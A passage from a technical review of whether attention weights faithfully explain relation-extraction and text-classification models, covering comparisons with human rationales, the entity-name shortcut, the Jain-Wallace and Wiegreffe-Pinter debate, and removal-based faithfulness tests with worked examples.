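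There were exceptions. SpanBERT sometimes gave the right answer while LIME highlighted words that merely tend to accompany the relation, such as the date and place in a sentence about a cause of death. In other cases LIME highlighted the right words but SpanBERT gave the wrong answer, because some labels, such as a person's origin and country of residence, are hard to tell apart.

Studies of neighbouring tasks have also found a weak match. In language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025), in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, compared a recurrent network's attention weights on this task with the words that people had highlighted, and found only a loose relation. A simple score based on the similarity of word vectors in the two sentences matched the highlights better than the attention weights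 did.

### Trigger words and reading times

Some evidence for attention comes from studies without human rationales. In *Investigation of BERT Model on Biomedical Relation Extraction*, Su and Vijay-Shanker (2020) added an attention layer on top of BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text. The three tasks were to find interactions between proteins, between drugs, and between chemicals and proteins, with the names replaced by tags. The added layer raised F1 by between 1.1 and 2.3 points on these tasks. Su and Vijay-Shanker showed one sentence per task, and in each the weights were large on a trigger word ("activates", "inhibits" and "mediated"). They chose sentences that BioBERT misclassified without the new layer and classified correctly with it, so these are likely to be favourable cases.

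Their second analysis covers each full dataset. In sentences with a relation, they averaged the weight of every word that appears within three words of an entity, and listed the top ten for each task. Most of these words are triggers, including "interact" and "bind" for proteins and "inhibit" for drugs. But the protein list also includes "human", "protein", "domain" and "receptor", which name things more than relations. Counting only nearby words also improves the result, since it leaves out much of the text where attention could have given high weight to the wrong words.

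They also compared six trigger words in sentences with and without a relation. "Associate", for instance, had a much larger average weight when the two proteins interacted. This is more informative than the list because it suggests that the weight depends on context as well as the word. Some of the difference could still come from sentence length, since softmax weights tend to be smaller in longer sentences. These averages also don't measure how often the largest weight in a sentence falls on the word that a biologist would mark.

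Attention can also be compared with readers' eye movements, which don't depend on anyone's opinion about what counts as evidence. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) used recordings of 12 native English speakers who read 407 sentences while looking for relations. They ranked the words by how long people had looked at them and compared the ranking with several models. The average attention in BERT's last layer correlated weakly with reading time or not at all.

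A measure called attention flow did much better, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 for most sentences. It treats the attention tables of successive layers as a network of pipes, with each weight as a pipe's capacity, and calculates how much can flow from one word to another. Training BERT on relation extraction did not raise the correlation. A much older model of eye movements, which has no information about the task and works largely from the predictability of words, achieved a correlation close to BERT's. Attention flow therefore seems to match how people read in general, and the correlation does not show that BERT and the readers used the same evidence for the relation.

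### The shortcut through entity names

In all these comparisons, a poor match could mean either that the explanation is wrong about the model or that the model uses different evidence than people do. For example, a model can predict the relation from the entities' names without using the rest of the sentence.

Shahbazi and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut by replacing each name with a detailed type, such as "city" for "Windhoek". In another version, they gave the network both the name and the type. The table shows tau for predictions that were both confident and correct.

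| Network and input | Attention | Gradient times input | Saliency | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective attention, names | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Selective attention, types | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Selective attention, names and types | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| DirectSup, names | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| DirectSup, types | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DirectSup, names and types | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

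Replacing names with types raised every score. With both names and types, attention's tau in the first network fell sharply to 0.24, but this version was the most accurate of the three. The area under its precision-recall curve, up to a recall of 0.4, was 27.4, compared with 26.1 for types alone and 25.1 for names alone. Shahbazi and colleagues conclude that a network without names has to find the relation in the text, which makes its explanations better.

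The attention figures only partly fit that conclusion. The original network had the names too, and its tau was 0.69, almost as high as with types. If names alone made the network rely less on the text, its tau should have been low. Perhaps a name and a type together identify the relation more reliably than either does alone, but the experiment doesn't test this. The results are also averages of three training runs, with no measure of spread. The rise in saliency from 0.19 to 0.36 supports the conclusion better, and DirectSup shows a similar rise.

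Experiments that change the text give more direct evidence of the shortcut. In *Explaining Relation Classification Models with Semantic Extents*, Klöser, Büsgen and colleagues (2023) used news and conversation data in which an entity can be a name or a common noun, such as "wife". They showed two people only the two entity phrases, then revealed more of the sentence in steps until each person could choose a relation. They did the same with RoBERTa, another relative of BERT. The people usually needed some context, while RoBERTa often settled on its final answer from the two phrases alone. Its F1 score was 0.86 on those answers and 0.77 on the others, so the shortcut works well on this dataset.

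Klöser and colleagues tested what happens when the shortcut fails by having ChatGPT rewrite the context so that the same two phrases stood in a different relation. For example, "the wife of one of my friends" describes a family relation, but "his wife and one of my friends are coworkers" does not. RoBERTa changed its answer in 84% of the rewritten sentences when it had needed the context in the original, but in only 41% when it had based its original answer on the phrases alone. Each figure comes from 120 sentences built on 12 pairs of phrases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

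The shortcut seems to be even stronger in documents. For *Did the Models Understand Documents?* (Chen, Chen and Zhou, 2023), annotators marked every word they relied on for 7,342 facts in 699 DocRED documents. With all of these words hidden, six leading systems, including ATLOP, still predicted between 79% and 89% of the relations they had predicted before. Given only the names of the two entities, the systems reached an F1 of 53%, about 85% of their normal performance. Replacing the names with ones that never occur in the training data cut the best system's F1 from 67.1 to 7.6.

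Unfamiliar names may also hurt a system's performance for other reasons, so that last drop probably overstates how much the system depends on the original names. The result with names alone is stronger evidence. DocRED comes from Wikipedia, which is also part of BERT's training data, so a system built on BERT may already have been trained on many of the same facts.

Chen and colleagues also used integrated gradients to find which words mattered to the systems. This method is similar to gradient times input but adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. For the fact that the gymnast Věra Čáslavská was a Czech citizen, the top words were her name, "and", "1960" and a comma, whereas the annotators had marked "and their nation". Over all the facts, the agreement between the systems' top words and the human evidence was below 10%, where 100% is a perfect match. The systems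 with higher agreement also changed their predictions more often when the human evidence was hidden, although Chen and colleagues could compare only five systems.

In this case, a developer can learn something true about the systems from the poor match. An explanation that highlighted "their nation" would have looked much better but, judging by the experiments, would usually have been wrong.

### A good match with the wrong dependence

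A tau of 0.69 also doesn't establish that the output depended on the highlighted sentences. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the standard dataset for language inference contains accidental clues to the label, such as words about animals. If a model exploits those clues, a sensible-looking explanation of its output is suspect.

The design of the tests can hide the problem. Tang and Surdeanu excluded the entities themselves from the comparison so that all methods were scored on the same words. This is fair to the methods, but if the network relied mainly on the types of the two entities, no explanation could score higher for showing that. Sentence-level tests have a similar limitation, because every sentence in a bag contains both names. In the Čáslavská example, the system's top words and the annotators' words came partly from the same sentence, so a test that scored whole sentences would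 have counted this as a success.

In the selective attention network, attention ranked about 85% of the sentence pairs as the annotators did, and gradient times input about 60%. The two scores must therefore disagree on at least about a quarter of the pairs, although both describe the same predictions. The comparison with people favours attention, but people can't observe what the network used. Gradient times input might match them less well because it reflects the network's reliance on something they would never choose, or because it estimates the network's behaviour poorly.

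Hu and colleagues' artificial bags give the clearest example of a network that weights sentences well but still depends on names. They tested their networks on the irrelevant sentences alone, where the text expresses a different relation and only the names can indicate the right one. A network without attention scored 0.850 out of 1, while the network whose weights had picked the good sentence 88% of the time scored 0.434. Attention had evidently made it rely more on the text, which is an advantage. But with 80 relations to choose from, 0.434 is far above chance, so the names still provided much of the information. The network without attention also did better on the complete bags, scoring 0.910 against 0.878.

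The bag for Marie Curie and Warsaw shows how this can happen. In the earlier example, only the two sentences about her birth had positive scores. Suppose instead that the encoder recognises the relation from her name and the city's. All three sentences contain both names, so each might have a score of 2. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, attention still ranks the sentences as a person would, but the logit is 2, the same as it would be with all the weight on the sentence about her visit.

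## Whether different weights can give the same prediction

When every sentence in a bag has the same score, as in the last example, the output does not depend on the attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested how often trained networks behave like this and concluded that attention weights should not be treated as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the tests did not support such a broad conclusion.

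### The argument against attention

Jain and Wallace were concerned with faithfulness, not plausibility. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Attention weights that faithfully explain an output should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients and leave-one-out.
2. Very different weights should give a different output. If they don't, they explain the output as well as the original weights do.
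3. In the recurrent networks that Jain and Wallace tested, the weights did not consistently meet either requirement.
4. Standard attention weights therefore do not provide faithful explanations.

Jain and Wallace open with a negative film review that contains the words "what a waste of time". The network put a large weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They then found a second set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same probability. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so it is misleading to highlight "waste" as the reason.

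They tested classification, question answering and language inference. The classification datasets covered the sentiment of sentences and film reviews, the topics of news items and newsgroup posts, tweets about drug reactions, and two sets of hospital discharge summaries. For question answering they used CNN articles and bAbI, a set of short artificial stories, and for inference they used SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. None of the datasets concerns relation extraction. But their main network, a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer, is close to Zhou and colleagues' relation classifier, so the results probably carry over to attention over words in extractors of that type. The results are harder to apply to attention over the sentences in a bag, because a bag has few weights and the encoder processes each sentence separately.

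### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

To test the first requirement, Jain and Wallace computed Kendall's tau between the attention weights and two other scores for each word, leave-one-out and the absolute value of gradient times input (with the attention weights held fixed). They repeated the gradient comparison with a much simpler averaging encoder, which computes each word's vector from that word alone. The table gives the mean tau for some of their datasets, with a range where the classes differ.

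| Dataset | LSTM, gradients | Averaging encoder, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
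| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Language inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Across the datasets, tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the LSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 with the averaging encoder. This means that attention and gradients gave the same order for 54% to 74% of word pairs with the LSTM and for 74% to 92% with the averaging encoder. Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement was lower with the LSTM because each of its hidden states may contain information from the whole text.

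Tau counts every pair of words, including pairs where neither word matters and the order is arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that this could lower the figures. But it should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two agreed with each other more than either did with attention, by at least 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. Jain and Wallace also accepted that attention might agree well with the other scores on the few most important words. This matters because an explanation usually highlights only a few words.

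Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing, but Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) did not. In *Order in the Court*, they compared attention with five other methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP. In an LSTM, the other methods had a mean tau of 0.43 with one another and 0.18 with attention, so attention was the outlier, as Jain and Wallace had found. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the figures were 0.11 and 0.17, so the other methods disagreed with one another at least as much as with attention. Low agreement therefore can't count against attention in particular.

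Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods doesn't measure their quality unless the right ranking is already known. A ranking of words describes only a small part of what a network does, and several rankings may describe it equally well. Saliency and gradient times input differed on the toy logit $2a - b$, and neither was wrong. The first requirement is therefore weak. A low tau is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which score is at fault.

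### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace tested the second requirement in two ways. In both, they ran the encoder once, kept its hidden states and changed only the attention weights.

In the simpler test, they randomly reassigned the weights to different words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They measured the change as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes, this equals the size of the change in either class's probability. The median change was 0.006 for the film review and was also very small for many other texts, even when a single word had most of the original weight.

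However, *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) found that shuffling the weights in the same kind of network lowered F1 by 4 to 5 points on single sentences and news items, and by 13 to 22 points on film reviews, newsgroup posts and discharge summaries about anaemia.

The other test was a deliberate search. For each text, Jain and Wallace used an optimisation procedure to find adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that leave the output almost unchanged. They allowed a change of 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. To measure the difference between the original weights $\alpha$ and the new weights $\alpha'$, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

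$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha'_i \ln\frac{\alpha'_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{\alpha_i + \alpha'_i}{2} .$$

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when no word has weight in both sets. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to this maximum.

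The main exception was the Diabetes dataset, where the network decides whether a discharge summary has the code for diabetes. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search could not move them far. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries almost certainly indicate the disease, so the prediction fails without enough weight on them. When the network predicted no diabetes, the weights could change freely, which makes sense because few summaries contain a word that rules the disease out.

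Relation extraction may show a similar contrast. A trigger word such as "daughter" is a strong sign of a relation, much like the words that indicate diabetes, but usually no word expresses the absence of a relation. *PARE* (Rathore, Badola and colleagues, 2021) joined the sentences of a bag into one passage and gave each relation its own attention over all the tokens, including padding, the filler tokens that bring every input to the same length. For relations that did not hold, about 90% of the attention weight was on the padding, compared with 0.1% for relations that did. Shading the passage by attention weight would therefore show the user almost nothing about why a relation was absent.

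### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter raised two objections. One is to the second requirement itself. They argued that the existence of another explanation does not make the first one wrong, because attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". They were not surprised that other weights can give the same prediction, since there are many weights to set and only one output to match.

When the logit is a weighted sum, as in the bag model, the weights only have to sum to 1 and produce the original logit. With $T$ items whose scores are not all equal, these two equations leave $T - 2$ directions in which the weights can move, as long as none becomes negative. An average IMDb review in these experiments has 179 words, which leaves 177 directions. If a bag has two sentences with different scores, the weights can't move at all. Most bags in FB-NYT have only a few sentences, so a search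 on them would have much less freedom than Jain and Wallace had with reviews.

The other objection is that attention weights are not free parameters, because a network computes them with a component trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from that component and chose new ones separately for each text. They did not show that any trained network would produce these adversarial weights, and they conceded that the weights might be unlikely given the trained attention component.

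In one of Jain and Wallace's bAbI examples, the story is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question asks where Sandra is. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that the original weights emphasised "garden" in the sentence about Sandra, while the adversarial weights emphasised it in the sentence about John. The output changed by only 0.003. In Jain and Wallace's network, the question affects the answer only through the attention weights. The adversarial search sets those weights directly, so it bypasses the step that connects the answer to Sandra. The result shows that the final layer can get "garden" from either sentence, but the bypassed step determines which one the network normally uses.

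Wiegreffe and Pinter followed these objections with four tests on LSTMs for two-way classification.

#### Uniform weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a dataset is a poor test case if a network does just as well on it when every word has the same weight, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". With uniform weights during both training and testing, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. It fell only from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, and by less than 0.01 on the two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets and kept SST as a borderline case. This test undermines part of the evidence for step 3 of the argument, because it removes datasets on which changing the weights could hardly matter.

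However, a network can depend on its attention weights even if a different network does equally well without them. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019), training a network on IMDb with uniform weights lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, but imposing uniform weights on a network that had learned its own lowered it by 6.3 points. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test is therefore better for judging datasets than for judging what a particular network uses.

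Vashishth and colleagues also argued that attention matters much more when the input is a pair of texts. On SNLI, uniform weights lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among the three labels. But their classifier received only a weighted sum of the first sentence, so the second sentence could affect the result only through the weights. Neely and colleagues passed both sentences to the classifier, and uniform weights lowered its accuracy only from 80.7% to 80.4%. The importance of attention therefore depended more on how the researchers connected the network than on the task.

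Gao, Han and colleagues (2021) ran the equivalent comparison on bags for relation extraction in *Manual Evaluation Matters*. They trained some networks with selective attention over sentences and others with a plain average, and scored them on manually checked labels. PCNN is an older encoder based on convolutions, which process short stretches of words. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve.

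| Encoder and data | Plain average | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| PCNN, New York Times | 52.9 | 56.8 |
| PCNN, Wikipedia | 78.1 | 77.5 |
| BERT, New York Times | 56.7 | 51.2 |
| BERT, Wikipedia | 89.9 | 70.9 |

Attention helped in only one of the four cases, and with BERT it made results considerably worse. By the standard that Wiegreffe and Pinter set, only PCNN on New York Times data would be a good test of whether attention over sentences explains an extractor's output. With BERT, a developer would have little reason to choose the attention network. By contrast, attention helped *PARE*, which attends to tokens in the joined passage. Removing its attention step lowered the area from 53.4 to 48.5 on a New York Times dataset.

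#### Different random seeds

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same procedure produce different networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks with different seeds to measure how much the attention weights vary from this randomness alone. On SST the weights changed surprisingly little. On Diabetes they varied widely for texts in the negative class, which makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

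This result provides a baseline for the divergences in step 3, but it doesn't entirely support attention as an explanation. If two equally good networks highlight different words in the same summary, each explanation might be right about its own network, but neither would be a reliable guide to the evidence in the text.

#### Frozen weights in a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether attention weights are arbitrary by transferring them to a simpler network that processes each word separately. They kept the weights fixed and trained the rest of the network. If the weights mark informative words, the simpler network should do well with them.

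#### Adversaries trained as whole networks

In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to give the same outputs as the original with different attention weights. For each text, the training procedure minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) .$$

Here $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original network and TVD is total variation distance. KL measures how much two sets of weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training rewards a difference. The adversary must compute its weights for every text with the same learned parameters, so this test answers the objection that weights cannot be set independently for each text.

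The table combines the last two tests. It describes the adversaries with $\lambda = 0.001$, which Wiegreffe and Pinter also used as guides for the simpler network.

| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the original LSTM | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| F1 of the simpler network with uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| F1 of the simpler network with weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
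| F1 of the simpler network with the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| F1 of the simpler network with the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| F1 of the adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Divergence of the adversary's weights (at most 0.69) | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |

The simpler network predicted better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so ordinary training does not produce arbitrary weights. The adversary's weights led to much worse predictions on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that adversarial weights are not equally good explanations, which contradicts step 2.

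That conclusion depends on what an explanation is supposed to describe. The guide test measures whether the weights fall on words that are informative about the label, which is mainly a fact about the texts. On IMDb, the adversary's weights were poor guides, but it classified reviews as well as the original LSTM did, so it must have used information that its weights do not show. A developer who trusted this network's weights would be misled, even though it is a complete network and performs normally.

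The IMDb result supports Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. The adversary's weights diverged from the original's by 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69, but its output changed by only 0.022 on average. An adversary trained only to imitate the original, with no reward for different weights, had already changed the output by 0.011. On Diabetes, by contrast, a similar divergence lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that their results lend some support to the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but they objected that choosing weights separately for each text greatly exaggerates how easy it is. For a review line containing "brilliant and moving performances", for instance, Jain and Wallace's method could put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread its weight over several words.

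Tutek and Šnajder repeated this test and found it hard to interpret. The adversary has to reproduce the original network's mistakes as well as its correct outputs, which probably pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and makes different weights harder to find. The divergence also doesn't show whether weight has moved to another good piece of evidence or to an irrelevant word.

### Two sentences that say the same thing

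The bag for Marie Curie and Warsaw shows why this distinction matters. In the original version of the example, the two birth sentences score 2, the visit scores −1, and weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give a logit of 1.7. Suppose that someone moves most of the first sentence's weight to the second, so that the weights become 0.05, 0.85 and 0.1. The logit is now

$$0.05 \times 2 + 0.85 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 1.7 ,$$

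exactly as before. By the second requirement, the original weights have failed as an explanation, because very different weights give the same output.

But the logit stays the same because the two birth sentences state the same fact. Either one is sufficient, since the logit would be 2 if the bag held only that sentence. The new weights shift some attention from one good reason for the output to another, without revealing a hidden one.

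Jain and Wallace anticipated this reply. They agreed that a text may contain several plausible explanations, but maintained that a model should then highlight all of them. They accepted that others might settle for an explanation that is merely sufficient. By their stricter standard, the original weights do well because they highlight both birth sentences. The new weights do badly because they highlight only one and rank the sentence about the visit above the other birth sentence, although the visit counts against the relation.

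The example does show that a user can't conclude from the weights 0.5 and 0.4 that the first birth sentence was more important to the outcome than the second, because swapping those weights would leave the logit unchanged. The products of weight and score, 1.0 and 0.8, correctly describe how this network added up its logit, but they don't establish that the output needed the sentences in those proportions. A user can still conclude that the birth sentences produced the output and the visit did not, because the logit stays at 1.7 only if the birth sentences have a total weight of 0.9 and the visit keeps its 0.1.

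Even this claim fails in the version where all three sentences score 2 because the network recognises the names. All the weight could move to the visit sentence without changing the logit. An adversarial search would find alternative weights in both versions, but they could differ more from the originals in this one. Moving all the weight to the visit sentence gives a divergence of about 0.53, while the largest possible divergence when the visit sentence scores −1 is about 0.22.

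Shuffling the weights separates the two cases more clearly. The weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 can be assigned to three sentences in six ways. When the visit scores −1, the logit depends only on the visit's weight, and is 1.7 for a weight of 0.1, 0.8 for 0.4 and 0.5 for 0.5. The median change in the probability is about 0.16. When every sentence scores 2, shuffling has no effect. A small median change is therefore stronger evidence against an attention explanation than a single alternative set of weights that gives the same prediction.

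The film review looks more like the second case, since the word "was" gives little further reason to call a film bad. Tutek and Šnajder examined this by splitting the logit of an LSTM into one score per word, as in the bag model. In a sentence they plotted, most words, including some with no sentiment of their own, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. On the news dataset, the average probability from a single word was 0.86 to 0.89. Weight can then move almost anywhere without changing the output because most words give similar predictions, not because the text contains many separate pieces of evidence.

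The objection about free parameters also applies to the bag. To produce the new weights, the attention component would have to weight the second birth sentence 17 times as heavily as the first, whereas it originally weighted the first 1.25 times as heavily as the second. It uses the same query for "born in" in every bag, so a change that large would probably alter the weights in many other bags. Still, trained networks do give unequal weights to equivalent sentences, as in Hu and colleagues' two reports of Amadou Diallo's killing. Users should therefore expect a trained network to weight one of two equivalent sentences more heavily for reasons irrelevant to the fact.

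### The later debate

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research that followed. It reports that several researchers supported Jain and Wallace with other tests, such as removing the words with the most attention, while others supported the reply. Ju and colleagues, for example, argued that a network with altered weights is no longer a trained model, so the alterations are meaningless. According to the review, Pruthi and colleagues showed that developers can train models to give little weight to words the models still use.

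Part of the disagreement is about what researchers should compare. Following Jacovi and Goldberg, Bibal and colleagues point out that Jain and Wallace looked for different explanations of a single output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter compared whole models. The two teams also expect different things from an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that if an explanation only has to be plausible, it can stand even when alternatives exist. But they regard the adversarial weights as a reason for caution for researchers who want "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. Bibal and colleagues found that studies were hard to combine because they used different tasks and encoders, and they considered how to measure faithfulness an open question.

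*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the value of attention as contested and notes that most of the evidence comes from classifiers, not from models that generate text. It is less controversial that a model's output does not uniquely determine its attention weights, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states as a general limit. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that observing one pattern of attention does not prove that the pattern was necessary, and describes a shift towards experiments that change attention heads directly.

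Developers still offer the weights as explanations in the weaker sense. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a system that predicts which laws apply to a legal case, using attention over the sentences of the case. Its developers treat attention as an explanation, but not the only one. They check the explanations by removing the sentences with the highest weights and recording whether the predictions change.

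## Whether predictions change when the attended text is removed

Jain and Wallace moved attention weights from word to word, but every word stayed available to the network. A more direct test of faithfulness is to remove the attended text. If an output depended on the words or sentences with the largest weights, removing them should change it more than removing text with small weights. The test only compares the network's outputs before and after the removal, so it needs no human rationales and works for wrong outputs as well as right ones.

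### Removing one sentence from a bag

In the bag model, the effect of removing a sentence follows directly from the weights and scores. Let $m$ be the logit, with the constant $b$ set to 0. When sentence $n$ leaves the bag, softmax divides each remaining weight by $1 - a_n$, so that the weights again sum to 1. The new logit is $(m - a_n s_n)/(1 - a_n)$. Leave-one-out, as Shahbazi and colleagues define it, is the old logit minus the new one:

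$$LOO_n = m - \frac{m - a_n s_n}{1 - a_n} = \frac{a_n (s_n - m)}{1 - a_n} .$$

In the original bag for Marie Curie and Warsaw, $m$ is 1.7.

| Sentence | Weight | Score | Logit without it | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Warsaw is the birthplace of Marie Curie. | 0.4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Marie Curie visited Warsaw in 1932. | 0.1 | −1 | 2.0 | −0.3 |

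Unlike the weights, these numbers have the right signs, but their sizes are misleading. Removing the first birth sentence lowers the probability of the relation only from 0.85 to 0.80, so the sentence looks unimportant, but the drop is small because the other birth sentence is still there. In a bag with only the first birth sentence and the visit, removing the birth sentence would lower the logit from 1.5 to −1, giving it a leave-one-out score of 2.5 instead of 0.3.

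Leave-one-out scores therefore understate the effect of evidence that another sentence repeats. Removing both birth sentences lowers the logit by 2.7, although their separate scores add up to only 0.5. If every sentence has the same score, $s_n$ equals $m$ and every leave-one-out score is zero. A developer who sees only the zeros can't tell whether all the sentences express the relation or the prediction depends only on the two names.

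The formula also helps explain why leave-one-out and attention can rank sentences so differently. In a bag of two sentences, it reduces to $a_1(s_1 - s_2)$ for one and $a_2(s_2 - s_1)$ for the other, so the sentence with the higher score always ranks first, whatever the weights. In Shahbazi and colleagues' experiment, attention matched the annotators' judgments on far more sentence pairs than leave-one-out did. If their network had no nonlinear layer after the weighted sum, it must often have put more weight on the good sentence while giving the irrelevant one a higher score.

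### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the removal of attention weights in networks that sort questions by topic and reviews by rating, into five or ten classes. Some networks had one layer of attention over all the words, and others had two, first over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences. They ran the encoder on the full text, set a weight in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum passed to the classifier would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened in training.

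In the bag model, this procedure is the same as deleting the sentence. In most of Serrano and Smith's networks it is a weaker intervention, because the encoder has already mixed information from neighbouring words or sentences into the remaining vectors. Serrano and Smith chose it to test whether the weights reflect the importance of the vectors that the attention layer receives. If the weights fail even that test, they are unlikely to reflect the importance of the original words.

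For each text, they removed the item with the largest weight, separately removed another item chosen at random, and compared the effects. Removing the top item changed the output probabilities more in the vast majority of cases, and in most of the exceptions the two items had nearly equal weights. The weights therefore contain some information about importance. But even when the top item's weight was 0.4 higher than the random item's, the two removals often had almost the same effect.

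The predicted class rarely changed. For networks with recurrent encoders and attention over sentences, neither removal changed the class in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing the top sentence changed it in at most 16% of texts, although the average text had only 4 to 16 sentences. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because texts repeat evidence. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which can be enough to identify the topic.

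To allow for this, they removed items in order of weight until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Finding the smallest possible set would have meant trying every combination, so they compared attention with other rankings. One was random, another used the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and a third multiplied that gradient by the weight. In the bag model, the gradient is proportional to the sentence's score $s_n$, so ranking by gradient alone orders sentences by how strongly each supports the relation on its own.

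Removing text in order of attention often took fewer removals to change the prediction than removing it in random order, but ranking by gradients did better still. In ten of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where gradients needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

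Attention did better when only one item could be removed. In 14 of the 24 networks, removing the item with the largest weight changed the class more often than removing the item with the largest gradient. In those networks, attention is therefore worse at identifying groups of items that matter together. This is a problem for explanations that highlight several words, because a reader will assume that the highlighted words jointly account for the output.

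Many networks' answers stayed the same until most of the text was removed, especially in networks with attention over hundreds of words. No short list of words would fully explain such an answer, whichever score produced the list. Answers changed much sooner in networks without an encoder, and in these networks attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many positions.

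### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A change of class is a coarse measure. In the Curie bag, a fall in probability from 0.85 to 0.51 would count as no change. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human rationales, used the probabilities themselves. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class given the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. Then

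$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r) .$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability falls when the rationale is removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the rationale is kept, so a low value is good, despite the name. The table shows both measures for the Curie bag, where the full text gives a probability of 0.85.

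| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First birth sentence | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.88 | −0.04 |
| Both birth sentences | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.88 | −0.04 |
| Visit | 0.88 | −0.04 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

The first birth sentence is sufficient but far from comprehensive, because removing it leaves the other birth sentence in place. Only the two birth sentences together do well on both measures. Sufficiency is negative here because the network's confidence is higher without the sentence about the visit. When Jain and Wallace demand all the plausible explanations, they are in effect demanding comprehensiveness.

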